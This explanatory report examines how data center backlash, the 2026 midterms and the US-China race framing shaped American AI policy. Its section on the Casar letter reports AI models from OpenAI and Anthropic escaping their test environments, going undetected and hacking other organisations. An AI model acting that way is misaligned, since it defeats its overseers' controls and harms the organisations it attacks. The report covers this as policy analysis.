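Congress offered very little before the election. In late September, the only plausible action before the vote was a "relatively toothless" measure on the cost of electricity, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Republicans proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. It failed to pass, and its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers". President Trump instead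 defended the industry, writing in August that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

Officials now have to interpret the result, and they may get it wrong. If enough members of Congress believe that their colleagues lost their seats over data centers, they will act on that belief whether or not it is true. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, repeats Newsweek's claim about defeated incumbents while describing how the new Democratic majorities might restrict data centers or make their operators pay more of the costs. Some Democrats are more cautious. Mamo warned against treating the opposition as a national mandate, since parts of the country want the investment.

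Trump could block any federal crackdown, so the first changes are likely to come from cities and states. More cities moved to ban data centers in the week after the election. Democrats also gained full control of state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. Among Republicans, the clearest shift came before the election, from candidates like Abbott who were trying to keep their seats.

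Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked federal, state and local officials for "clear rules for how the industry builds". The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said it expected the winners to try to enact the moratoriums they had promised, and warned that towns would lose tax revenue. Crowley, by then governor-elect of Wisconsin, was already discussing proposals, including making developers disclose more about their water and energy use, requiring community support before a project could go ahead, and protecting residents from the cost of the electricity it would use.

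## Does pressure over data centers and jobs change policy on AGI?

Pressure over data centers and jobs has so far changed US policy on AGI very little. Most federal action on frontier models in 2026 followed an AI company's announcement about its own systems, while anger over data centers and jobs mainly led to local bans, campaign promises and bills about electricity. As of early December, no federal law requires a company to test a frontier model or get approval before releasing one. The midterms could change this indirectly, because they gave control of congressional committees to a party in which several members already wanted such rules.

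The table lists the main acts and demands by date. Only the lawsuit targets AGI by name, so for the others it makes more sense to ask whether they affect how companies train, test or release frontier models.

| Date | Act or demand | Effect on frontier models | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and December 2025 | State laws in California and New York | Companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Advice from insiders |
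| March 25, 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Indirect: no new data centers until a law requires approval before release | Public discontent, combined with experts' warnings |
| May 13, 2026 | Letter from 35 House members | Voluntary early access, and monitoring of new abilities | Anthropic's Mythos announcement |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order | Voluntary government access before release | Mythos again |
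| August 10, 2026 | Casar letter | None directly: it asks for hearings | Hacking by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests |
| November 12, 2026 | Lawsuit by four nonprofits | Would stop the development and release of new models | The hacking incidents and executives' own warnings |

### From Mythos to an executive order

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. Thirty-six days later, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the House wrote to the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity. Their letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), is mostly about software flaws. Anthropic had reported that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Five of the letter's seven requests are mainly about finding, fixing and sharing information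 about such flaws.

The other two requests concern the models themselves. One was for a voluntary framework through which AI companies would give trusted defenders early access. The other was for a process for noticing when a model reaches a new level of ability in hacking, in helping with weapons of mass destruction, or in AI research, including developing successor models. AI that builds its own successors is close to the center of most worries about AGI. But the signers did not ask for mandatory tests or mention jobs or data centers.

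On the day they sent the letter, Anthropic staff demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors, according to *House Homeland gets live demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nickel and Miller, 2026). Mythos only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The announcement was sudden and revealed possible harm, but the company knew about the danger first and chose what to disclose.

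The government already had a remedy for the problem, as Kingdon's theory would predict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, earlier agreements let a federal standards agency examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agency's AI center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which advocates stronger AI safeguards, suggested that the White House consider covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, because a threshold based only on a model's characteristics could become obsolete.

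A draft executive order would have gone much further by requiring a 90-day review before release. President Trump canceled the signing on May 21 because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", as The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports. He signed a weaker version on June 2. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), the emergence of new frontier models prompted the change in an administration that had consistently resisted such measures.

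The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which a company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified measure of hacking ability. In principle, a model could match people at most mental tasks and still not be covered if it was bad at hacking. The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval.

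The order does not address job losses or household electricity bills. Large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted stricter rules for AI, but Trump moved from a mandatory review to a voluntary one. Mythos put frontier models on his agenda, and concern about losing America's lead apparently determined his response.

### The hacking incidents and the Casar letter

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during tests. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) described the incidents in an August 10 letter to the Speaker of the House. An OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access reportedly used an unknown security flaw to escape its test environment, went undetected for days, and attacked another company. Anthropic's models left their test environment three times.

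Anthropic's incidents resulted from a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, according to a letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office. The test environment was left connected to the internet, although the evaluator had told the models that they had no access. The earliest incident was in April and went undetected for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure seems to have prompted Anthropic to review its records, since the review began two days later, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office.

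The 19 signers of the August 10 letter asked for immediate public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. They asked what regulation would prevent further incidents but did not propose any. They then added that AI threatened to displace millions of workers. The hacking came first, both in time and in the letter, so the signers were using alarm about frontier models to draw attention to jobs. This is the reverse of pressure over jobs changing policy on AGI.

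All 19 were Democrats, and only Ro Khanna had also signed the Mythos letter. That letter came from a bipartisan group interested in cybersecurity, while the 19 were closer to their party's left wing and more hostile to the companies. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 lawmakers questioned OpenAI and 22 questioned Anthropic in separate letters. Doris Matsui, who helped lead the letter to OpenAI, had also signed the Mythos letter, so the groups had some contact. In the follow-up, the lawmakers complained that Anthropic had not given them the information they asked for, but as members of the minority they could not force it to.

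### A data center bill with a condition about models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made the most direct attempt to turn opposition to data centers into rules for AI models. They announced their bill on March 25, two weeks before Mythos. Sanders, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposes to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes one or more laws that meet three conditions:

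- The federal government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI, and there must be policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers must not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the affected communities must be able to reject them.

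The halt would cover any data center used to develop or run AI models at scale, and some other sites that use more than 20 megawatts. It would last until one of the new laws expressly ended it.

The bill's text relies on experts far more than on angry residents. Most of its 16 findings are warnings or predictions from people like Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, and only one is about a particular data center. The announcement from Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". But local opposition to data centers came before the bill, and had already featured in several states' elections in November 2025. The sponsors combined the data center moratorium many voters wanted with a call to pause AI development, which few had demanded.

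The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would not itself set any rule for frontier models, and companies could keep training them in existing data centers. Approval before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like those in July, at least one of which involved an internal test model. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). When the sponsors first announced the plan, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and the previous Congress did not pass it.

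### State laws written before the anger peaked

State legislatures have passed the only American laws aimed specifically at frontier models, and the first two came before the surge of data center politics in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois later passed its own law.

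None of this requires developers to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model. In 2024, California considered a stricter bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions before training and to be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their 2025 report emphasized transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, based the new bill on that idea, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

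Insiders made this policy, with legislators, academics, safety groups and companies arguing over the details for two years while most voters paid little attention. The result only partly fits Culpepper's account. Companies helped weaken the rules but could not prevent them, and one company supported them.

### The lawsuit

Nine days after the midterms, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. The nonprofits also say they have had to divert their own resources to deal with the danger.

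The lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) is the only case here that directly seeks to halt training. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including the development of AGI or superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

The suit was probably not a result of the election, since lawyers presumably needed more than nine days to prepare it. The plaintiffs mainly cite cyberattacks by AI systems and executives' statements that the technology could destroy humanity. One plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had wanted more than voluntary measures since at least June. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, responded to Trump's order by saying that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs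 Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

The suit does not need a majority in Congress or the president's signature. But a judge would have to use a general business law to stop most of an industry, which seems unlikely. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

### How the pressure could carry over

Focusing events led to fast federal action, but this consisted only of voluntary measures and letters. Insiders worked slowly and won binding state laws with modest requirements. Electoral pressure was by far the most prominent of the three routes, but it had produced no rules on frontier models by early December. It still might, in several ways.

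The companies that build frontier models also build or rent many of the data centers. A politician who has campaigned against OpenAI over electricity bills loses little by voting to require safety tests that OpenAI dislikes. Opposing the industry on a second issue would be easier still if lawmakers fear its super PACs less after the midterms.

Groups with different complaints can form a coalition around a shared demand. The plaintiffs in the November suit include a consumer group (Public Citizen), a child safety group (Heat Initiative) and a group focused on advanced AI (the Alliance for Secure AI). Such a coalition can get meetings with more lawmakers than any member could alone, but a lawmaker can address one group's complaint and ignore the others.

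Companies need data centers to house the enormous numbers of chips that train frontier models. If enough communities refuse data centers, training could slow down even if nobody intended it to. How much it slows depends on how companies use the chips they already have. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 30,000 train new models and 70,000 serve customers. If it can't build anything more, it can still double its training capacity by moving 30,000 chips from serving customers to training. Doubling it again would take another 60,000 chips, and only 40,000 would be left to move. A long national halt would therefore eventually limit training. Local bans would limit it much less, because a company that one county rejects can build in another, or abroad.

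Politicians who win because of prices or data centers also bring their views on other issues, including AGI, into office. Investors apparently saw this possibility. Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, partly because of concern that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

### Why it may stop at the data center

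The best reason to doubt that this pressure will change AGI policy is that the public's main complaints can be resolved without restricting frontier models. A town can ban a data center. A state can make the owner pay for the power lines, and the company can agree and still train a larger model there. Bernard found almost no objections to AI itself in the state data center bills of 2026. Once officials have dealt with electricity costs, some of the pressure goes away, and a safety rule that depended on it would lose support.

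Public opinion on data centers also seems to move separately from opinion on AI models. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose sharply while demand for AI regulation hardly changed. If anger about data centers spread easily to AI models, we would expect both to rise.

Congress also has limited time, so a committee that spends its spring on electricity prices has fewer days to consider model testing. Data centers could even make rules for frontier AI harder to pass by turning AI into a partisan issue. More than half of the signers of the Mythos letter were Republicans, and they might be less willing to join Democrats who have just campaigned against them over AI.

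### Do people trade one worry for another?

Critics of warnings about human extinction have often similarly argued that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

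In one study, people who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants were generally much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk. This is good evidence against the claim that worrying more about one AI risk makes the public worry less about others.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments than about public opinion. A survey respondent can be very worried about two problems at once, whereas a committee chair who schedules one hearing has to leave out another. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to months of campaigning. They suggest that advocates can warn about AGI without losing an audience that cares about jobs, but they don't suggest that Congress will act on both.

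### What the federal government does about testing

As of December 2026, federal testing of frontier models still rests on voluntary agreements, and many of the terms are not public. In August, an official said the administration had finished the framework that Trump's June order called for (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). A month later, the White House still had not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and even the list of models it covered was unclear (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

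Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary review can work like a license if companies expect trouble when they refuse, and they had some reason to. In June the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's latest models, and *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) describes the restrictions as sweeping. A bipartisan group of House members asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Both groups wanted to know the rules, and neither was asking the government to stop overseeing frontier models.

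The federal center that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about their independence.

The administration also has a nonbinding accord with frontier companies. On December 3, the leaders of its AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). Outside auditing would become more common without any new law if the companies meet that deadline, but the accord gives the government no legal way to make them comply.

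### What the next Congress plans

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and AI regulation will be a big priority, according to *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Their plans cover both data centers and frontier models, but Chuck Schumer, who is expected to become Senate majority leader, has so far emphasized data centers. He said two days after the election that protecting consumers from higher energy costs would be among his priorities. In the House, Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one "mega" data center bill, according to a report on the trade site that carried the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

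Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has the clearest plan for frontier models. She intends to push legislation requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and another measure clarifying that companies can be liable when AI systems act harmfully. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes two proposals that would give AI safety a permanent place in Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI safety, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. In the House, George Whitesides, Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

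Trahan and all three founders of the caucus signed the Mythos letter in May, so their interest in frontier models came before the election. The election put the Democrats among them in the new majority, which can schedule hearings and compel testimony, including from the executives whom Casar's group wanted to question in August. In October, Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, joined other senior Democrats in asking five companies to report cases in which their AI acted in ways its designers did not intend. From January, Democrats could back such requests with subpoenas.

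Passing a law will be much harder. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Democrats could instead attach a testing requirement to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

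## How did AI come to be described as a race with China?

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates mainly from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. At first, the race was for military and commercial strength. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior officials in the Biden administration increasingly saw it as a race for AGI. The Trump administration still called it a race but mostly defined winning as getting the world to use American technology.

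### From a Chinese plan to an American commission

Transformer's 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives the fullest history of this framing. After China's plan came out, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS used a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* to describe a technological contest at least as important as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars in government funding, warning American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

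Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a scandal over Facebook users' personal data. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI.

Washington was already becoming warier of China for reasons that had little to do with AI. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, traces the return of great-power competition to the national security and defense strategies of 2017 and 2018. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. It found that American uncertainty about China's intentions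 steadily gave way to a conviction that China was a competitor or wanted to overturn the existing order. People who warned of an AI race therefore had an audience ready to believe them.

The description of AI as a race with China gained official backing in 2021 from the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission's report warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

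The commission gave officials a list of things to do about China, which most earlier warnings had lacked. It also supplied people, including Jason Matheny, who was later one of several officials whom *WIRED* credited with the key work on the chip export controls of October 2022.

### How common was the language?

Race language was rare in the news. CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, looked for it in more than 4,000 articles about AI that Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most of these articles used the competition frame to explain the state of the world. The Americans who used it to argue for a change came mostly from the technology sector, the Senate and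 the Defense Department.

In *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), the center then searched a much larger set of 7.9 million articles, published by 325 news sources from 2012 to 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and counted how often they used each of four frames.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
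| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

In 2020, the competition frame was about as common as the other three combined, but only about 1 in 100 articles about AI used it.

The count is both too broad and too narrow. It includes rivalry between companies, and the articles mentioned Google more than any other organization. But it would have missed a sentence like "China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030", because a competitive term such as "arms race" or "battle" had to appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI. Also, 509 of the 1,702 uses (30 percent) came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases that organizations write to publicize themselves.

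The frame's share of AI articles fell from its 2015 peak and then leveled out. Schiff found that it rose sharply in Congress over part of the same period, reaching about a quarter of members' AI tweets by the end of 2019. The methods differ, but the two results suggest that the frame spread faster among politicians than in the press.

No one seems to have repeated CSET's count for the years since ChatGPT. In the closest study, *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) analyzed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four frames dominated, including one Stone calls "Journey-Race" and one based on war. This suggests that competitive language was common by then, but it does not show how much of it was about China.

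### The prize becomes AGI

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular, including the possibility that China would reach AGI first. The Biden administration introduced its chip controls a month before ChatGPT's release. Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. After ChatGPT's release, more senior officials began to take AGI seriously.

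It is hard to know how far this went, because officials mostly spoke about it in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who had held background conversations with Biden's top officials. The officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but the reporters got the impression that every decision aimed "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". This is a paraphrase of unnamed people, and it leaves unclear whether all of them had AGI in mind.

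China also came up at the public "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes the hearings, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the participants' shared assumptions. Speakers tied AI to American values such as innovation and democracy, which made criticism of the industry seem almost unpatriotic. Industry witnesses also described AI as inevitable, yet so fragile that strict rules could stop its development.

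### The argument for a lasting advantage

The AGI version of the race rests on an argument with three steps, each of which had its own label in Washington:

1. AGI will arrive soon ("short timelines").
2. Progress will then be very fast ("fast takeoff").
3. The first country to get there will gain a lead that others can never close ("decisive strategic advantage").

If all three are true, a few months could decide which country dominates the world, and almost any measure that slows China looks worthwhile.

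The second step matters most for a country with a small lead. Suppose American AI is six months ahead of Chinese AI. If AI ability doubles every year, on some agreed measure, American systems are about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. But if AI starts building better AI and ability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes American systems 64 times as capable.

Even then, the advantage would not last, because Chinese systems would reach the same level half a year later unless the United States used the time to prevent it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described one way to do this in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while limiting rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming democracies. Countries that refused would face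 the group's superior military.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most dramatically that year in *Situational Awareness*. The essay warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar program to build computing infrastructure and power supplies. It predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would later come to take AGI seriously, so evidence that China was not racing in 2024 does not refute that prediction.

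Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned the third step in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* in October 2025. Froman asked what could put the winner in a completely different position if both countries reach AGI perhaps six months apart. Someone who accepts the second step can answer that a great deal could happen in six months if AI were improving that fast, but someone who expects steadier progress has no such answer. Froman also doubted that anyone will be able to identify the moment when AI becomes AGI.

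*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, disputes the related belief that the United States can "lock in" its current advantages in chips, cloud computing and frontier models. It argues that American officials wrongly assume other governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology.

People can easily give the whole argument too much credit because each step sounds plausible. If each of the three steps has a 60 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is about 22 percent. That is too low to treat the argument as fact, but high enough to take it seriously given the stakes. The argument also assumes that the winner could control its own AGI.

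### DeepSeek and a new finish line

On January 20, 2025, President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best American ones. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon lost much of its market value. According to *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025), the confident story of American leadership in AI collapsed that month. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that held American companies back.

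The US government then adopted the language of a race. The day after attending the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In May, the Senate held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" (UTS, 2025). On July 23, the administration published a plan with the same title and more than 90 policy actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. This AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

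The plan's second sentence defines winning as having the largest AI "ecosystem", rather than as reaching AGI. Whoever has it is expected to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Sacks has similarly described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI progress since then, including mathematical results in 2026, makes "proven wrong" look premature. Transformer describes the administration as divided on AGI.

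Whether it makes sense for the United States to sell advanced chips to China can depend on what the race is for. A sale helps China in a race to AGI, but it is a small win for the United States in a race for market share.

### Who promoted the frame, and what they stood to gain

Transformer mainly argues that companies and investors promoted the idea of an AI race with China because it helped them get what they wanted from Washington. The table summarizes its evidence.

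| Who | What they said | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Funded a group whose ads warned of an AI race with China | Fewer state AI laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Paid for a website saying a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No mandatory safety tests for AI companies |
| OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan | Faster data center construction, government customers, looser copyright rules |
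| Palantir and Scale AI | Urged the military to adopt AI before its adversaries did | Defense contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million |
| Anthropic | Warned that China could surpass the United States if it built powerful AI first | Export controls that hold back Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Chip sales abroad |
| Aschenbrenner | Called for a huge build-out to beat China | A hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests in energy, chips and data centers |

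(Transformer does not spell out what Anthropic and Nvidia gain, but it is fairly obvious from their businesses.)

Some evidence suggests that the tactic works. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen, a founder of the investment firm, has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who has criticized describing AI as a race, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything in Washington can get it done. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, finds that companies have used the idea of an arms race to resist regulation since the mid-2010s.

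But we can't tell from the companies' motives whether they are wrong, because a company can profit from fear of a real threat. The table also shows that Anthropic and Nvidia cited the race with China to argue for opposite policies on chips, so at least one of them must be mistaken about how to win it.

Transformer has interests of its own, which it discloses. Its primary funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation has also funded CSET and the research organization RAND, both of which the article lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer was therefore willing to investigate organizations that share its funder. But the foundation focuses on global catastrophic risks, and a story about companies using China to defeat safety rules fits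 that focus well.

The article draws on a research paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Transformer called the paper forthcoming, but by October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) was citing it as "When the chips are down", so at least a version was presumably in circulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

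Critics of the race framing are less independent than they may seem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Responsible Statecraft's article quotes Hashim as its expert on lobbying.

### The case that the rivalry is real

Many analysts outside the AI companies think the rivalry is real and its outcome will matter for decades. Most of their case does not depend on anyone building AGI. Militaries already use AI to analyze intelligence and plan operations, and manufacturers use it to run factories. A country that adopts AI faster will probably be richer and better armed.

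*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by the consulting firm American Global Strategies, argues that AI can improve almost every part of an economy and a military at once, whereas earlier breakthroughs such as nuclear weapons gave a few countries an advantage for a limited time. In the firm's view, countries that fall behind would depend on foreign technology and be open to coercion. If China supplied most of the world's AI, it could also set the standards for how other governments use it, including for surveillance. The firm calls the contest "a marathon, not a sprint" and thinks attempts to slow China down are likely to backfire.

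Williams, who was at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory when he wrote his article, calls the struggle for leadership in AI and innovation the defining geopolitical contest of the century. He cites a June 2024 address in which President Xi Jinping urged scientists to fight on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". Xi was talking about science and technology in general, so this is weak evidence of a race to AGI, but it suggests that Americans did not invent the rivalry by themselves. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the same year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so at least one Chinese lab evidently wanted to compete at the frontier.

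Others compare the stakes to those of the Cold War. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, likens the contest to the nuclear arms race and the space race in urgency and scope. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, sees a moral contest underlying the military and economic one, because AI will influence more and more of human experience.

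NIPP (2026), another American think tank, argues that the United States and China compete over technology because they have opposed preferences about how to organize the world. If so, it would make little difference if American officials stopped calling the competition a "race". NIPP also accuses China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, which would be a reason to doubt that an agreement on AI could replace competition.

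The two sides are often arguing about different races. Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. This objection is strong if China's leaders are not pursuing AGI. It is much weaker against Williams or American Global Strategies, because China can compete for military and economic power without aiming at AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes both a race among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and considers both barely controlled.

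### One race or five?

Kahl, the former Pentagon official, also thinks the competition is real but that Washington has misunderstood it. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish at least five races with China:

- **Innovation.** This is the race to AGI. The United States leads, but China's best models are only months behind.
- **National security.** Both countries are trying to turn AI into military and intelligence advantages. American agencies lack early access to the newest models and are slow to buy them.
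- **The economy.** China is ahead in using AI and robots in manufacturing, while the United States is stronger in software.
- **Global infrastructure.** Each country wants others to use its chips, data centers and standards. American companies concentrate on wealthy countries, which leaves China an opening to sell cheaper, "good enough" systems elsewhere.
- **The race to the bottom.** Each side is tempted to cut corners on safety in order to keep up, which makes misuse, accidental military escalation and loss of control more likely.

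Froman's figures support Kahl and Mitre's concern about manufacturing. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, and American factories about 34,000. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the House select committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and AGI, but like Kahl and Mitre, he questions that premise.

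Kahl and Mitre support strict export controls and do not reject the idea of winning. But they doubt the third step of the AGI argument, because being first may not be decisive as frontier models become easier for others to obtain. Victory would then depend on who uses the technology best. They also want narrow cooperation with China on safety, perhaps starting by exchanging information about AI incidents.

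Their account of five races is probably more accurate than a single sprint to AGI, but it is harder to act on because the five races need different policies, which can conflict. For example, rushing to win the first race could make the last one worse. A single race is much easier to explain to a senator. CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, calls the idea of an AI arms race a handy rhetorical device but an unhelpful guide for policy.

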